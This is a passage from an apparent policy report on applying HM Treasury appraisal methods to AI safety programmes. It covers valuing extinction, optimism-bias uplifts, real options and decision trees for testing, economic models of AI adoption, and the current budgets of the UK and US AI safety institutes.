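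| Value of a life | μ = 1 | μ = 1.25 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | £3,400 a year | £4,900 a year | £8,300 a year |
| £10 million | £1 a year | £170 a year | £2,300 a year |

Some of these combinations are hard to believe. Many people in poor countries live on far less than £8,300 a year and clearly value their lives, so a low value of life does not fit well with a high μ. At the other extreme, nobody could survive on £1 a year. A department that analyses severe poverty and mass death together should check the income at which its inputs imply that poverty is as bad as death.

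How much the limit matters depends on the tail. The next table shows the chain of ever-deeper slumps again, with μ at 2 and the loss in any one year capped.

| Largest loss allowed in a year | Expected loss if each step is half as likely | Expected loss if each step is a quarter as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years of consumption | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| 10 years | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| 100 years | 13% | 2.6% |
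| 1,000 years | 20% | 2.7% |
| No limit | Infinite | 2.7% |

With the thinner tail, the expected loss is nearly the same for any cap above ten years. With the fatter tail, it keeps rising slowly as the cap rises, and triples between a cap of 10 years and one of 1,000. An official could accept that, since other inputs to an AI safety appraisal are uncertain by much more than a factor of three.

Extinction is different because the loss is always at the limit, so a value of life five times as high makes the programme's benefit five times as large. Counting people who have not been born yet would raise the limit further, by an amount that depends on how many of them there would be. Pindyck's argument implies that the loss is finite, but it doesn't establish whether it is £140 trillion or a thousand times more.

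### What explicit welfare analysis would involve

Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis for transformational projects, as they do for very distant effects. This means estimating how well off people would be with and without the project, and comparing the two directly.

For an AI safety programme, officials would start by describing a few possible futures, including how many people are alive in each and how much they consume. They would turn consumption into wellbeing with a single formula, using the same μ throughout and a stated value for being alive. They would then weight each future by its probability, once with the programme and once without it. They would convert the difference in expected wellbeing into today's pounds only at the end, and compare it with the cost.

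Such a calculation discounts only for pure time preference. At 0.5% a year, wellbeing in year 30 counts for 86% as much as wellbeing now. Officials would not need to adjust separately for growth or risk, because the forecasts already show who would be rich or poor in each future.

Suppose the £1 billion programme lowers the chance of two disasters, one a ten-year slump that halves consumption and the other extinction. With μ at 1.25, and leaving out growth and time preference for simplicity, the calculation is:

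| Disaster | Cut in probability | Loss per person | Expected gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 1 in 10,000 | £189,000 | £18.90 |
| Extinction | 1 in 100,000 | £2 million | £20.00 |

The programme is worth about £39 per person and costs about £14, a benefit-cost ratio of 2.7. If officials had added up the lost consumption at today's prices, counting 40 years of it for each death, the ratio would have been 1.6.

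The same framework can include side effects that a list of separate benefits tends to miss. Several economists who answered the review's survey noted that transformational projects may change the growth rate, and AI safety policy could do so by slowing useful AI. The programme's net gain is about £25 per person, or 0.1% of one year's consumption. If its tests delayed new products enough to cause a one-off loss of that size, the programme would no longer be worthwhile.

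Freeman and Groom expect departments to object that they lack the staff and expertise for such work. The objection has some force for a £100 million-a-year programme, since the Treasury wants the effort spent on an appraisal to match the size of the proposal. The Treasury could do the welfare analysis once for a handful of AI disasters that are too large for ordinary methods, and publish standard values for them, much as the government sets a central price for carbon emissions. Departments could then appraise their programmes, which are small enough for ordinary methods, by multiplying those values by their own estimates of how far a programme lowers each risk.

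### Rules that do without probabilities

The third assumption behind present values is that officials can put a probability on each outcome. When they cannot, economists call the situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and discounting does not help. Freeman and Groom include catastrophic AI among their possible examples, but they warn that people often claim Knightian uncertainty when the probabilities are merely difficult to estimate. They advise the Treasury to accept the claim only in very limited cases.

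Several decision rules need no probabilities. Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have been. The table applies them to the worked example, in billions of pounds.

| Choice | AI is safe anyway | The programme prevents the disaster | The disaster happens regardless |
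|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 0 | −140,000 | −140,000 |
| Spend £1 billion | −1 | −1 | −140,001 |

Maximin favours spending nothing here, although people often assume it favours caution. In the worst case everyone dies whatever the government does, and the programme only adds its £1 billion cost. As long as an unpreventable disaster is possible, maximin rules out every safety measure that costs money. If officials left out the last column, the same rule would support the programme at almost any price.

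Minimax regret gives a more sensible answer if the programme cannot itself cause a disaster. The largest possible regret is then £1 billion from spending and nearly £140 trillion from not spending, so the rule favours spending. If the programme might also cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, the largest possible regret is £140,001 billion from spending and £139,999 billion from not spending, so the rule favours doing nothing. That £2 billion difference determines the result even if the programme is a thousand times more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one.

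Another awkward property of the rule is that adding a third option can reverse the choice between the first two, even if nobody would pick the third. Freeman and Groom mention a version of minimax regret designed for discounting, which they consider theoretically robust but highly complex and largely untested in practice.

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is not a good enough reason to delay cost-effective protection. Most economists would agree, and the Green Book already allows for this, but the weak form doesn't settle how much to spend. Under a strong form, nobody may release a new technology until they have shown that it is safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developers, who know most about their own systems. However, no amount of testing can show that an AI system is completely safe, and withholding a system also carries risks if it would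 have helped to find new medicines or repair insecure software.

A government could instead set a ceiling on the probability of disaster and look for the cheapest way to stay below it, as Gan's regulator does. Someone would still have to estimate probabilities, and the ceiling implies a price on extinction even if nobody sets one in advance. If ministers would pay £1 billion to lower the risk by 1 in 10,000 but would refuse to pay £2 billion, they are valuing the disaster at between £10 trillion and £20 trillion.

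## Optimism bias in costs and in promised benefits

The worked example assumes that the programme costs exactly £1 billion and achieves what its supporters expect. Public projects often cost more and achieve less than expected. HM Treasury therefore tells officials to correct for optimism bias at the start of an appraisal by raising the expected cost, lengthening the timetable and lowering the expected benefits.

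### The standard uplifts

An uplift is the percentage that officials add to a cost or a timetable. A department should base its uplifts on its own record, by comparing the forecasts in its past appraisals with what happened. A department with no such record can use the Treasury's generic table, which is more than twenty years old.

The table comes from Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), in which the engineering consultancy compared plans with results for 50 projects that each cost more than £40 million. It defined optimism bias as:

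(actual − estimated) ÷ estimated × 100%

For conventionally procured projects, the average was 47% for capital spending and 17% for the length of the works. The Treasury's guidance gives a range for each type of project:

| Project type | Uplift to capital cost | Uplift to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2% to 24% | 1% to 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4% to 51% | 2% to 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3% to 44% | 1% to 20% |
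| Non-standard civil engineering | 6% to 66% | 3% to 25% |
| Equipment and development | 10% to 200% | 10% to 54% |
| Outsourcing | 0% to 41% (running costs) | None given |

According to HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, the upper figure reflects the average overrun, not the worst, at the outline business case, when officials have chosen a preferred option but not yet a contractor. A well-managed project should reach the lower figure by the time officials sign a contract.

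Officials start with the upper figure and reduce it as they deal with the causes of overruns. In the guidance's example, a specialist hospital has an estimated cost of £100 million, which a 51% uplift raises to £151 million. Mott MacDonald's analysis of past overruns gives each cause a share of the uplift, for example 23% for an inadequate business case and 5% for poor contractors. The hospital's managers deal fully with four causes and partly with the business case, which cuts the uplift by about 24%, from 51% to 39%. The estimated cost falls to £139 million, plus £0.9 million for managing the risks.

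The February 2026 Green Book keeps this procedure and refers officials to the same table. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) is still current, and the Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (June 2026) takes its 66% uplift for a piece of infrastructure from that guidance. An official appraising an AI testing laboratory in late 2026 may therefore be relying on evidence from projects of the 1980s and 1990s.

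### Reference class forecasting

Planners usually estimate a project's cost by listing its steps and pricing each one, which leaves out problems they have not thought of. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed an alternative, reference class forecasting, from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on errors of judgement. A planner finds similar past projects, looks at how far their results differed from their forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast to match.

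The evidence comes mainly from transport. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for 58 rail projects, 34% for 33 bridges and tunnels, and 20% for 167 roads. Forecasts of use erred in both directions. Passenger numbers on 25 rail projects averaged about half the forecast, while traffic on 183 roads averaged nearly 10% above it. In 2005, the American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting, which bases estimates on the outcomes of similar past projects.

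The size of the uplift depends on how much risk of an overrun ministers will accept. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) recommended adding 15% to the estimated cost of a British road for an even chance of staying within budget, and 32% for an 80% chance. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) assessed later research on the Department for Transport's uplifts, which the department had commissioned from Oxford Global Projects. No comparable body of evidence exists for AI safety.

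Flyvbjerg also distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, where promoters skew their forecasts to win approval. Reference class forecasting corrects for both because it relies on the results of past projects rather than promises. This is useful for AI safety, where the people best placed to judge a research proposal often hope to receive the funding.

### Which past projects AI safety resembles

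The equipment and development class seems the closest match in the Treasury's table, since it covers software and "leading edge projects". But its 200% figure is weak evidence, because a single project greatly affected the average overrun of 214% in Mott MacDonald's sample. The uplift also applies only to capital spending, whereas an AI safety programme mostly pays for salaries and computing time. If £200 million of the £1 billion goes on equipment and software, adding 200% to that part and the 41% for outsourced services to the rest raises the cost to £1.73 billion and lowers the ratio from 14 to 8.1.

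Digital programmes are another possible comparison. The National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) describes the NHS's national IT programme, which delivered far fewer systems than planned after the department had "fundamentally underestimated the scale and complexity" of the work. A national system for reporting AI incidents could go wrong in the same way, because many organisations would have to use it. The comparison is weaker for a laboratory that rents computers and hires 200 researchers, because it has less to integrate.

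Research agencies are probably the best comparison for grants. They can control their spending fairly easily by fixing the size of each grant, so the uncertainty is mostly about what the research produces. Individual projects can fail often without the whole portfolio failing. If each of 20 independent projects has a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. If one success is enough, an official who applied a single project's failure rate to the whole portfolio would be too pessimistic.

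None of these classes covers the most important benefit, a lower chance of disaster. Mott MacDonald's formula compares the estimate with the actual result, but nobody will ever observe whether a programme cut that chance by 0.01 or 0.001 points. An official can still use a different reference class for each earlier step: government laboratories for costs, research agencies for the share of projects that produce a working method, and past technical standards for how often companies adopt one. Only the last step, from safer practice to a lower chance of disaster, would then rest on judgement alone.

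### Why the benefits deserve more doubt than the costs

Even if the 200% uplift applied to the entire budget, the programme would pass comfortably:

£14 billion ÷ £3 billion = 4.7

Costs would have to rise fourteenfold before they exceeded the programme's benefits, which is far beyond any average in the Treasury's table. If ministers cap the budget, costs may not rise at all, and optimistic costing will instead lead to fewer tests and less research than planned. If the full budget produced only a third of the planned work and a third of the benefit, the benefit-cost ratio would also be 4.7.

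A large shortfall in benefits is much easier to imagine. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the research produces a method that works, a 50% chance that developers then adopt it, and a 50% chance that it still works on the model that turns out to be dangerous. If the £14 billion assumes success at every step, the official should keep only a tenth of it:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

£1.4 billion ÷ £3 billion = 0.47

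| Cost | Benefits as planned | Benefits cut by 50% | Benefits cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 14 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 41% higher | 9.9 | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| 200% higher | 4.7 | 2.3 | 0.47 |

The Treasury's table gives no percentage for benefits, because Mott MacDonald could not find enough data to recommend one. The average shortfall it found was only 2%, but some business cases had not estimated their benefits, and most projects had no later evaluation. Where results were unclear, the researchers sometimes relied on the opinion of the person they interviewed. Under the guidance, officials instead calculate how far benefits could fall before they only equalled costs, known as the switching value, and consider how likely a shortfall that large is. In the worked example, benefits could fall by 93% if costs went to plan, or by 79% if costs tripled.

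The chance that a method will still work on later models could be far below 50%. AI developers replace their models often, and a test written for one generation may be too easy for the next or be designed to find the wrong faults. The table below assumes that the programme does the same useful work each year for ten years, and that the work then loses half its usefulness at regular intervals. It also assumes that costs are as planned, with no other corrections.

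| Time for work to lose half its usefulness | Ratio if the danger comes at the end of year 10 | Ratio if it comes at the end of year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Never loses any | 14 | 14 |
| 5 years | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| 2 years | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 year | 2.8 | 0.1 |

A programme that spends everything on testing current models is a poor investment if the danger arrives more than a few years after the programme ends. Trained researchers and methods that do not depend on one kind of model should keep their value for longer. Appraisers should correct for obsolescence separately for each activity, since a single percentage for the whole programme would hide the choice between them.

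Benefits can also disappoint even when every forecaster is honest and unbiased on average. Suppose ten programmes would each cut the risk by 0.001 points, but five are estimated to cut it by 0.01 points and the other five by 0.0001. A government that funds the five with the highest estimates will get a tenth of the benefit it expects. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It gets worse as estimates become less reliable, so it is a particular problem for AI safety.

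### Counting the same doubt more than once

An official who makes all these corrections can easily allow for the same risk of failure twice. Suppose researchers propose a method that has a one in ten chance of working and would lower the risk by 0.1 points if it did. The expected cut is 0.01 points, as in the worked example. If the official then removes 90% of the benefit because most research fails, the benefit-cost ratio falls from 14 to 1.4, even though the 0.01 points already allowed for failure.

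The researchers' probability may be too optimistic. If only one in fifty of the methods they had previously given a one in ten chance turned out to work, the official should replace their estimate with one in fifty, which gives a ratio of 2.8. Multiplying the two probabilities would count the same doubt twice. Additionality, the share of the effect that would not have happened anyway, justifies a separate deduction unless the 0.01 points already excludes what companies would have done without the spending.

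Mott MacDonald could not always tell whether the original project estimates in its data already included a contingency. An uplift based on estimates that exclude contingency is too large for a budget that includes it. Officials need to check what the forecaster has already allowed for before applying any correction.

An appraisal can also count doubt twice through the discount rate. Before 2003 the Treasury's rate was 6%, which in practice included an allowance for optimism. Boateng (2003), then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, announced that the new Green Book would "unbundle" the rate, lowering it to 3.5% and correcting for optimism separately. Mott MacDonald gave two good reasons for the separation. Projects differ in how risky they are, so one allowance does not suit them all, and a high rate favours projects whose costs come late. A £100 clean-up bill in year 30 counts as £36 at 3.5%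 but only £17 at 6%, so raising the rate to add caution makes the project look cheaper.

An official who raises the discount rate because AI safety research might fail would repeat that mistake. The chance of failure lowers the expected benefit. The 1% that the 2026 review recommends for the L term is for benefits that rise and fall with the economy. Freeman and Groom note that uncertainty can affect both the expected benefits and the rate. Adjusting both is legitimate if each adjustment covers a different risk.

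Ministers may allow for doubt again when they choose between options. In one of the Treasury's June 2026 examples, new technology to reduce pollution has the highest net value, £60 million, but the preferred option is a larger clean-up team worth £55 million, because it is less risky. If the £60 million is an expected value, it already includes the chance that the technology disappoints. Ministers may still prefer the safer option, but they then give up £5 million of expected value for certainty. There is little reason to give up much for certainty in the AI case, where complete failure would cost each resident about £14.

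### Benefits that appraisals leave out

All the corrections so far lower the ratio, but officials also often understate it by leaving out benefits they can't measure. Correcting for optimism makes such an appraisal less accurate. Suppose a department thinks the 0.01 points too speculative to use and counts only £1.2 billion of avoided cybercrime. The programme passes with a ratio of 1.2. If the department then adds the 200% uplift, the ratio falls to 0.4 and the programme fails, though nobody has counted its main intended benefit.

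Officials can limit this error by working out how much the missing benefits would have to be worth for the programme to break even. In the worked example, the ratio is 0.47 and benefits fall £1.6 billion short of costs, or about £23 per resident over ten years. The example leaves out smaller AI disasters, the value to ministers of independent advice, and any protection for people abroad. Cutting the chance of a £75 billion disaster by 2.1 percentage points would close the gap on its own. That is a large reduction for one programme to achieve, but the other omitted benefits could cover part of the gap, and a ratio below one does not by itself rule the programme out.

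Which error is larger depends on whether the appraisal includes the catastrophe. If it does, the £14 billion is probably far larger than any omitted benefit and is the least certain number in the calculation, so a severe correction is reasonable. If the appraisal leaves the catastrophe out, the total is more likely to be too low than too high, and officials should describe the missing benefit prominently beside the ratio. They should not use omitted benefits as a general excuse to skip the correction, since supporters of every failed project could have made the same argument.

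Better records would eventually reduce guesswork. HM Treasury reports that the government now consistently publishes business cases for major projects, so outsiders can compare what a programme promised with what it delivered. An AI safety programme could state in advance how many methods it expects to produce, how many developers will adopt them and how long they will remain useful. The 90% cut also assumes the government spends the full budget even if early results are poor, but it could stop a failing programme instead.

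## Real options: waiting, learning and irreversible harm

In the pessimistic version of the worked example, the research had a 40% chance of producing a method that works, and the expected benefit fell to £1.4 billion against a cost of £1 billion. Suppose officials can tell after three years whether the method works, and stop if it does not. The programme then always costs £300 million, but it costs the other £700 million only when the research has succeeded:

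£300 million + 0.4 × £700 million = £580 million

£1.4 billion ÷ £580 million = 2.4

Being able to stop the project raises the benefit-cost ratio from 1.4 to 2.4 without increasing the benefits. Economists use the term "real option" for the ability to expand, delay, change or stop a project after learning more. The term is an analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell.

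A government gains from the option to stop early only if it uses it. If ministers kept half of the failed programmes going, the expected cost would rise to £790 million and the ratio would fall to 1.8. Stopping may also cost money. HM Treasury tells officials to include possible cancellation fees in a proposal's expected cost, and a £100 million fee would lower the ratio from 2.4 to 2.2.

### Where the idea comes from

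The theory began with land use. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a government should develop a natural area that nobody can restore afterwards, given that people will later know more about what it is worth. They showed that an official who compares only expected benefits will develop too often, even if the official does not mind risk, because development removes the chance to act on later information. They called the value of that chance quasi-option value. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

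Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that can postpone a factory should build it now only if its present value exceeds its cost by at least the value of the option to wait, which the company gives up by building. Their measure of that option's value includes any gain or loss from the delay itself, while quasi-option value includes only the value of what people learn by waiting.

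### What the official guidance says

HM Treasury's 2026 Green Book has one paragraph on real options analysis, which it describes as a way to build flexibility into a proposal and use new information as it emerges. HM Treasury considers the method useful for proposals that are very uncertain or hard to reverse. The 2020 edition, quoted in Designing Buildings Wiki's *Real option theory*, defined it more narrowly as a way to estimate "the benefit of delaying a decision". The newer wording suits AI safety better, because the most useful kind of flexibility may be the ability to expand quickly. The UK government's supplementary guidance *Accounting for the effects of climate change* also lists the method among the ways to manage uncertainty about the climate.

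Freeman and Groom think the theoretical case for using real options is strong, particularly for large public projects. They report that the Dutch government has used them successfully, for example in developing Rotterdam's harbour, and that well over a third of American companies in one survey always or almost always use them. They also point out that uncertainty that moves with the economy raises a project's discount rate and so lowers its value, whereas greater uncertainty makes an option more valuable.

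In their summary report, Freeman and Groom say that real options suit irreversible problems, "such as extinction or lock-in", better than standard discounting does. Lock-in means that a choice has become too costly to reverse. The passage is about environmental scarcity, so they probably meant the extinction of species, but the reasoning also applies to human extinction. A discount rate shrinks a future loss by the same percentage whether or not anyone could repair it. A decision tree, which sets out choices and events in order, shows what a government could still do after each event.

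### A decision tree

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high. A £5 billion safety programme would then bring benefits worth £40 billion, but if the risk is low it would bring none. A government that commits now loses £1 billion on average:

0.1 × £40 billion − £5 billion = −£1 billion

Suppose a testing body that costs £0.1 billion can first find out whether the risk is high. The government then pays for the programme only if it is needed:

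0.1 × (£40 billion − £5 billion) − £0.1 billion = £3.4 billion

The information is worth £3.5 billion, so the government should pay no more than that for it. An official could easily miss this value. An ordinary appraisal would reject the £5 billion programme, and an appraisal of the testing body alone might find no benefit, because a test does not prevent harm by itself.

In the next table, the testing body sometimes misses a high risk or raises a false alarm, as real tests do, and the government acts on a warning only when doing so is worthwhile.

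| Chance of a warning if the risk is high | Chance of a warning if the risk is low | Value of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | £3.4 billion |
| 80% | 20% | £1.8 billion |
| 50% | 20% | £0.75 billion |
| 50% | 50% | −£0.1 billion |

In the last row, a warning is equally likely whether the risk is high or low, so ministers should ignore it, and the money spent on testing is wasted.

Testing also takes time, and a programme that starts late may achieve less. The plan still breaks even until the £40 billion benefit has fallen to £6 billion:

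0.1 × (£6 billion − £5 billion) − £0.1 billion = 0

If each year of delay halved the benefit, it would take about two years and nine months to fall that far.

### Money that is gone and harm that nobody can undo

The government cannot recover the £5 billion once it is spent, which is a reason to wait in case the risk turns out to be low. But it also has a reason to act early in case the risk is high, because nobody can undo a catastrophe. Testing first is better than committing now only if the expected savings exceed the cost of the test plus the expected benefit lost through delay.

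At a 10% chance of high risk, testing first saves an expected £4.5 billion. This exceeds the programme's entire expected benefit of £4 billion, so testing first is better even if the delay eliminated that benefit. At a 50% chance, testing first saves only £2.5 billion, and losing a small part of the benefit to delay is enough to make committing now the better choice.

| Chance that the risk is high | Value of committing now | Value of testing first, if delay does no harm | Testing first is best if the late benefit is at least |
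|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −£1 billion | £3.4 billion | £6 billion |
| 20% | £3 billion | £6.9 billion | £20.5 billion |
| 50% | £15 billion | £17.4 billion | £35.2 billion |
| 90% | £31 billion | £31.4 billion | £39.6 billion |

The plan can still be worthwhile after so much delay in the first row only because the risk is probably low. Someone who thinks the risk is probably high has good reason to be impatient with requests for more evidence, even if they agree with everyone else about the programme's cost and what it would achieve.

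The choice also depends on how much of the spending can be recovered. A government can sell computers or move staff to other work. If it could recover £3 billion of the £5 billion after learning that the risk was low, committing now would be worth £1.7 billion at a 10% chance of high risk, instead of losing £1 billion. Testing first would then be better only if the late benefit was at least £23 billion, compared with £6 billion if nothing could be recovered. A department that expects to need a programme quickly can therefore reduce the cost of being wrong by renting equipment and hiring people with skills useful elsewhere.

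### Capacity that can grow

Instead of spending £5 billion or only running tests, a government can run tests and also pay for things that would make a later expansion faster. Trained staff shorten the time between a warning and a response, because they can start work at once and teach new recruits. Shared standards let universities, companies and other countries' institutes join in without first agreeing on methods. A testing institute provides the warning and can also employ the first of those staff.

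Suppose that a government starting from scratch after a warning would take so long that the benefit fell to £20 billion. Testing first would then be worth only £1.4 billion. If a core of trained staff and agreed standards would keep the benefit at £40 billion, it is worth paying up to £2 billion for that core before anyone knows whether the risk is high:

0.1 × (£40 billion − £20 billion) = £2 billion

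This capacity needs upkeep, since staff leave and tests go out of date. At £200 million a year, ten years of waiting would use up the whole £2 billion. If the answer is likely within three years, the core costs £600 million and is a good investment. If it might take 15 years, the government should keep a smaller core, or give the staff enough useful work in the meantime to justify part of their cost.

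### When the warning comes too late

A warning is useful only if enough time remains to act on it. Suppose testing takes a year, ministers need six months to decide, and the programme takes two years to have any effect. The plan then offers no protection against a disaster within the first three and a half years, however accurate the test is.

Waiting can also leave too little time for research that has to build up. In Gan's scenario, the AI company needs about 17 months of safety research to bring its final system under the regulator's ceiling on danger. If it started 12 months before the deadline, the system would be more than three times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, and if it started six months before, about 14 times as dangerous.

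A late pause in development doesn't solve this. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of creating a more powerful one, which depends on how far capability advances. During a pause, the danger from creating new models stops, but the danger from models already in use continues. A pause also can't undo a breach of the ceiling that has already happened.

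Gan therefore examines what happens if the company does the safety research first and follows its original development path later. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a path that would have taken half of the company's computers takes only an eighth of them if the company starts a year late. The company can use the rest for customers and more safety research.

If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the version of this policy in which customers lose least begins with seven and a half months of safety research, and they lose 4.1% of the value of five years' services. Another version puts all the spare computers into safety research. Even if that research is only just productive enough to keep the regulator's promises, this version lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the services. Starting early also has drawbacks,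 because research may be more productive once researchers can study more advanced models, and early findings may lose value as the models change.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The decision tree assumes that a government can learn about the risk before it commits. Economists have modeled this learning in several ways and reached different conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI.

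Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn simply by waiting. Industries can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one, but a disaster may reveal that it does great harm, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. In the numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years, the chance falls to about 8%:

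0.2 × e^(−1) ÷ (0.2 × e^(−1) + 0.8) = 0.084

In the example, half of the industries using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and the harm in each industry is one to five times its output. The best policy is then to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more harm when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters little when the long-run gains are so large. If the harm is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement favours faster adoption instead.

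All of this caution comes from irreversibility, since the planner in the model is indifferent to risk. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the inputs, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are only illustrations. Quiet years are also probably less informative than the model assumes, because ten safe years with weak AI systems would be poor evidence about much stronger ones.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people learn about harm by using the technology. The model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so full adoption shows for certain whether AI is harmful. The table applies the model to a technology with a benefit of 1 and, if it is dangerous, a harm of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first.

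| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption without learning | With learning, if adoption is reversible | With learning, if adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | None | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | None | 100% | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

At a 35% chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period. But the 65% chance that the technology proves safe adds 0.59 to the expected total through benefits in the second period. Adopting it everywhere at once is therefore worthwhile because of what people learn, provided they can abandon the technology if it proves harmful.

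When adoption is irreversible, the opportunity to learn makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists more willing to adopt. At a 20% chance of harm, being able to learn lowers the best adoption rate from 100% to 69%, because adopting less limits the damage if evidence of harm emerges. At a 27% chance, it raises the best rate from zero to 45%, because the results of a partial trial may justify adopting more.

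Whether people can reverse adoption depends on how a company releases its AI. The company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that other people have downloaded. The type of harm matters too. Gans focuses mainly on harms such as job losses and misinformation, and argues that laboratory tests can miss effects that appear only when many people change their behaviour. Learning by doing is reasonable for harms like these because society can respond after they appear, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to respond.

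Gans also proposes funding AI designs that the market neglects, so that a regulator has a safer one to promote if the dominant design proves harmful. Like the trained staff, this is a real option because it costs money now and its main value is in making a later change possible.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, the developer knows at least as much as the regulator but is too keen to go ahead, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the developer chooses its own pace. If such a keen developer slows down voluntarily, it has probably seen a reason for caution that the public would share. Going slowly also keeps open the choice to halt later and gives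 safety researchers more time.

Other recent models favour controlled trials, known as regulatory sandboxes. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports them because they leave developers free to stop after bad news, and if a developer is pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxes on harm do not produce the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe what each one believes. They propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Such a policy needs people who can run and interpret trials, which strengthens the case for public spending on testing.

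### Probabilities, pilots and excuses for delay

HM Treasury warns that real options analysis usually requires probabilities for scenarios, which can give it "spurious accuracy". Freeman and Groom reply that an accurate present value requires probabilities too. They are right, but a real options analysis requires more of these probabilities. Officials have to estimate how likely the risk is to be high, how reliable the test is, and how quickly delay reduces the benefit. Koh and Sanguanmoo's proposed speed limit works whatever the developer knows, but even it starts from a probability that the technology is dangerous.

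If the test is perfect and delay causes no loss, testing first is the best choice in the decision tree whenever the chance of high risk is between 0.3% and 98%. An official who cannot say whether the chance is 5% or 50% can therefore still recommend testing first. The range narrows quickly if delay does harm. If waiting cuts the benefit to £20 billion, testing first is best only when the chance of high risk is between about 0.7% and 20%.

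Officials can justify almost any pilot or delay by appealing vaguely to keeping options open, because every pilot produces some information and more evidence may always arrive. They can check either claim by asking which result would change the decision, when it would arrive, and what would be lost by waiting. A pilot has no option value if ministers would do the same thing whatever it found. Nor is there any option value in a delay if nobody is doing the research and the information will not arrive without it.

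Ministers also have to act on what they learn. If there is an even chance that they would respond to a warning, testing first is worth £1.65 billion instead of £3.4 billion. They could improve those odds by agreeing in advance which test result would release the £5 billion. That would also make it harder for them to respond to a clear warning by asking for another study.

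## How governments have appraised AI safety and other catastrophe programmes

Governments already fund several testing bodies like the hypothetical one in the decision tree. Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), probably has the largest budget among them.

### Current budgets

In its research and development plans to 2029/30, DSIT allots the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that. The Chancellor added £120 million just before the October 2026 Budget, in a package set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the extra money would bring the institute's funding to £100 million a year, which happens to be the programme's cost in the worked example.

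The same package provides £165 million for defences against biological threats, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. A Green Book appraisal would count those credits as a cost to society, though probably at less than face value, since running a model costs a company less than it charges customers.

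The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. For the 2026 financial year, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for work on AI, of which up to $10 million could go to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's current budget at $11 million and sets out a request for $28 million in 2027. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes 34 more posts for AI research as a whole and a cut of more than half to the agency's total budget.

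Congress has not yet decided on CAISI's increase. The 2027 financial year began on 1 October, and agencies have been running on a stopgap law that lasts until 11 December, which Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* when the House passed it. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels as still unsettled. Stopgap laws mostly hold agencies to the previous year's rate, so CAISI has probably entered December without the increase.

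Canada promised C$50 million over five years when it opened its AI safety institute in November 2024. Japan's institute, which opened the same year, is part of a public technology agency and relies partly on staff from several ministries. The European Commission's AI Office both promotes the AI industry and enforces the AI Act, so its budget is a poor measure of what Europe spends on safety.

### The reasons officials give

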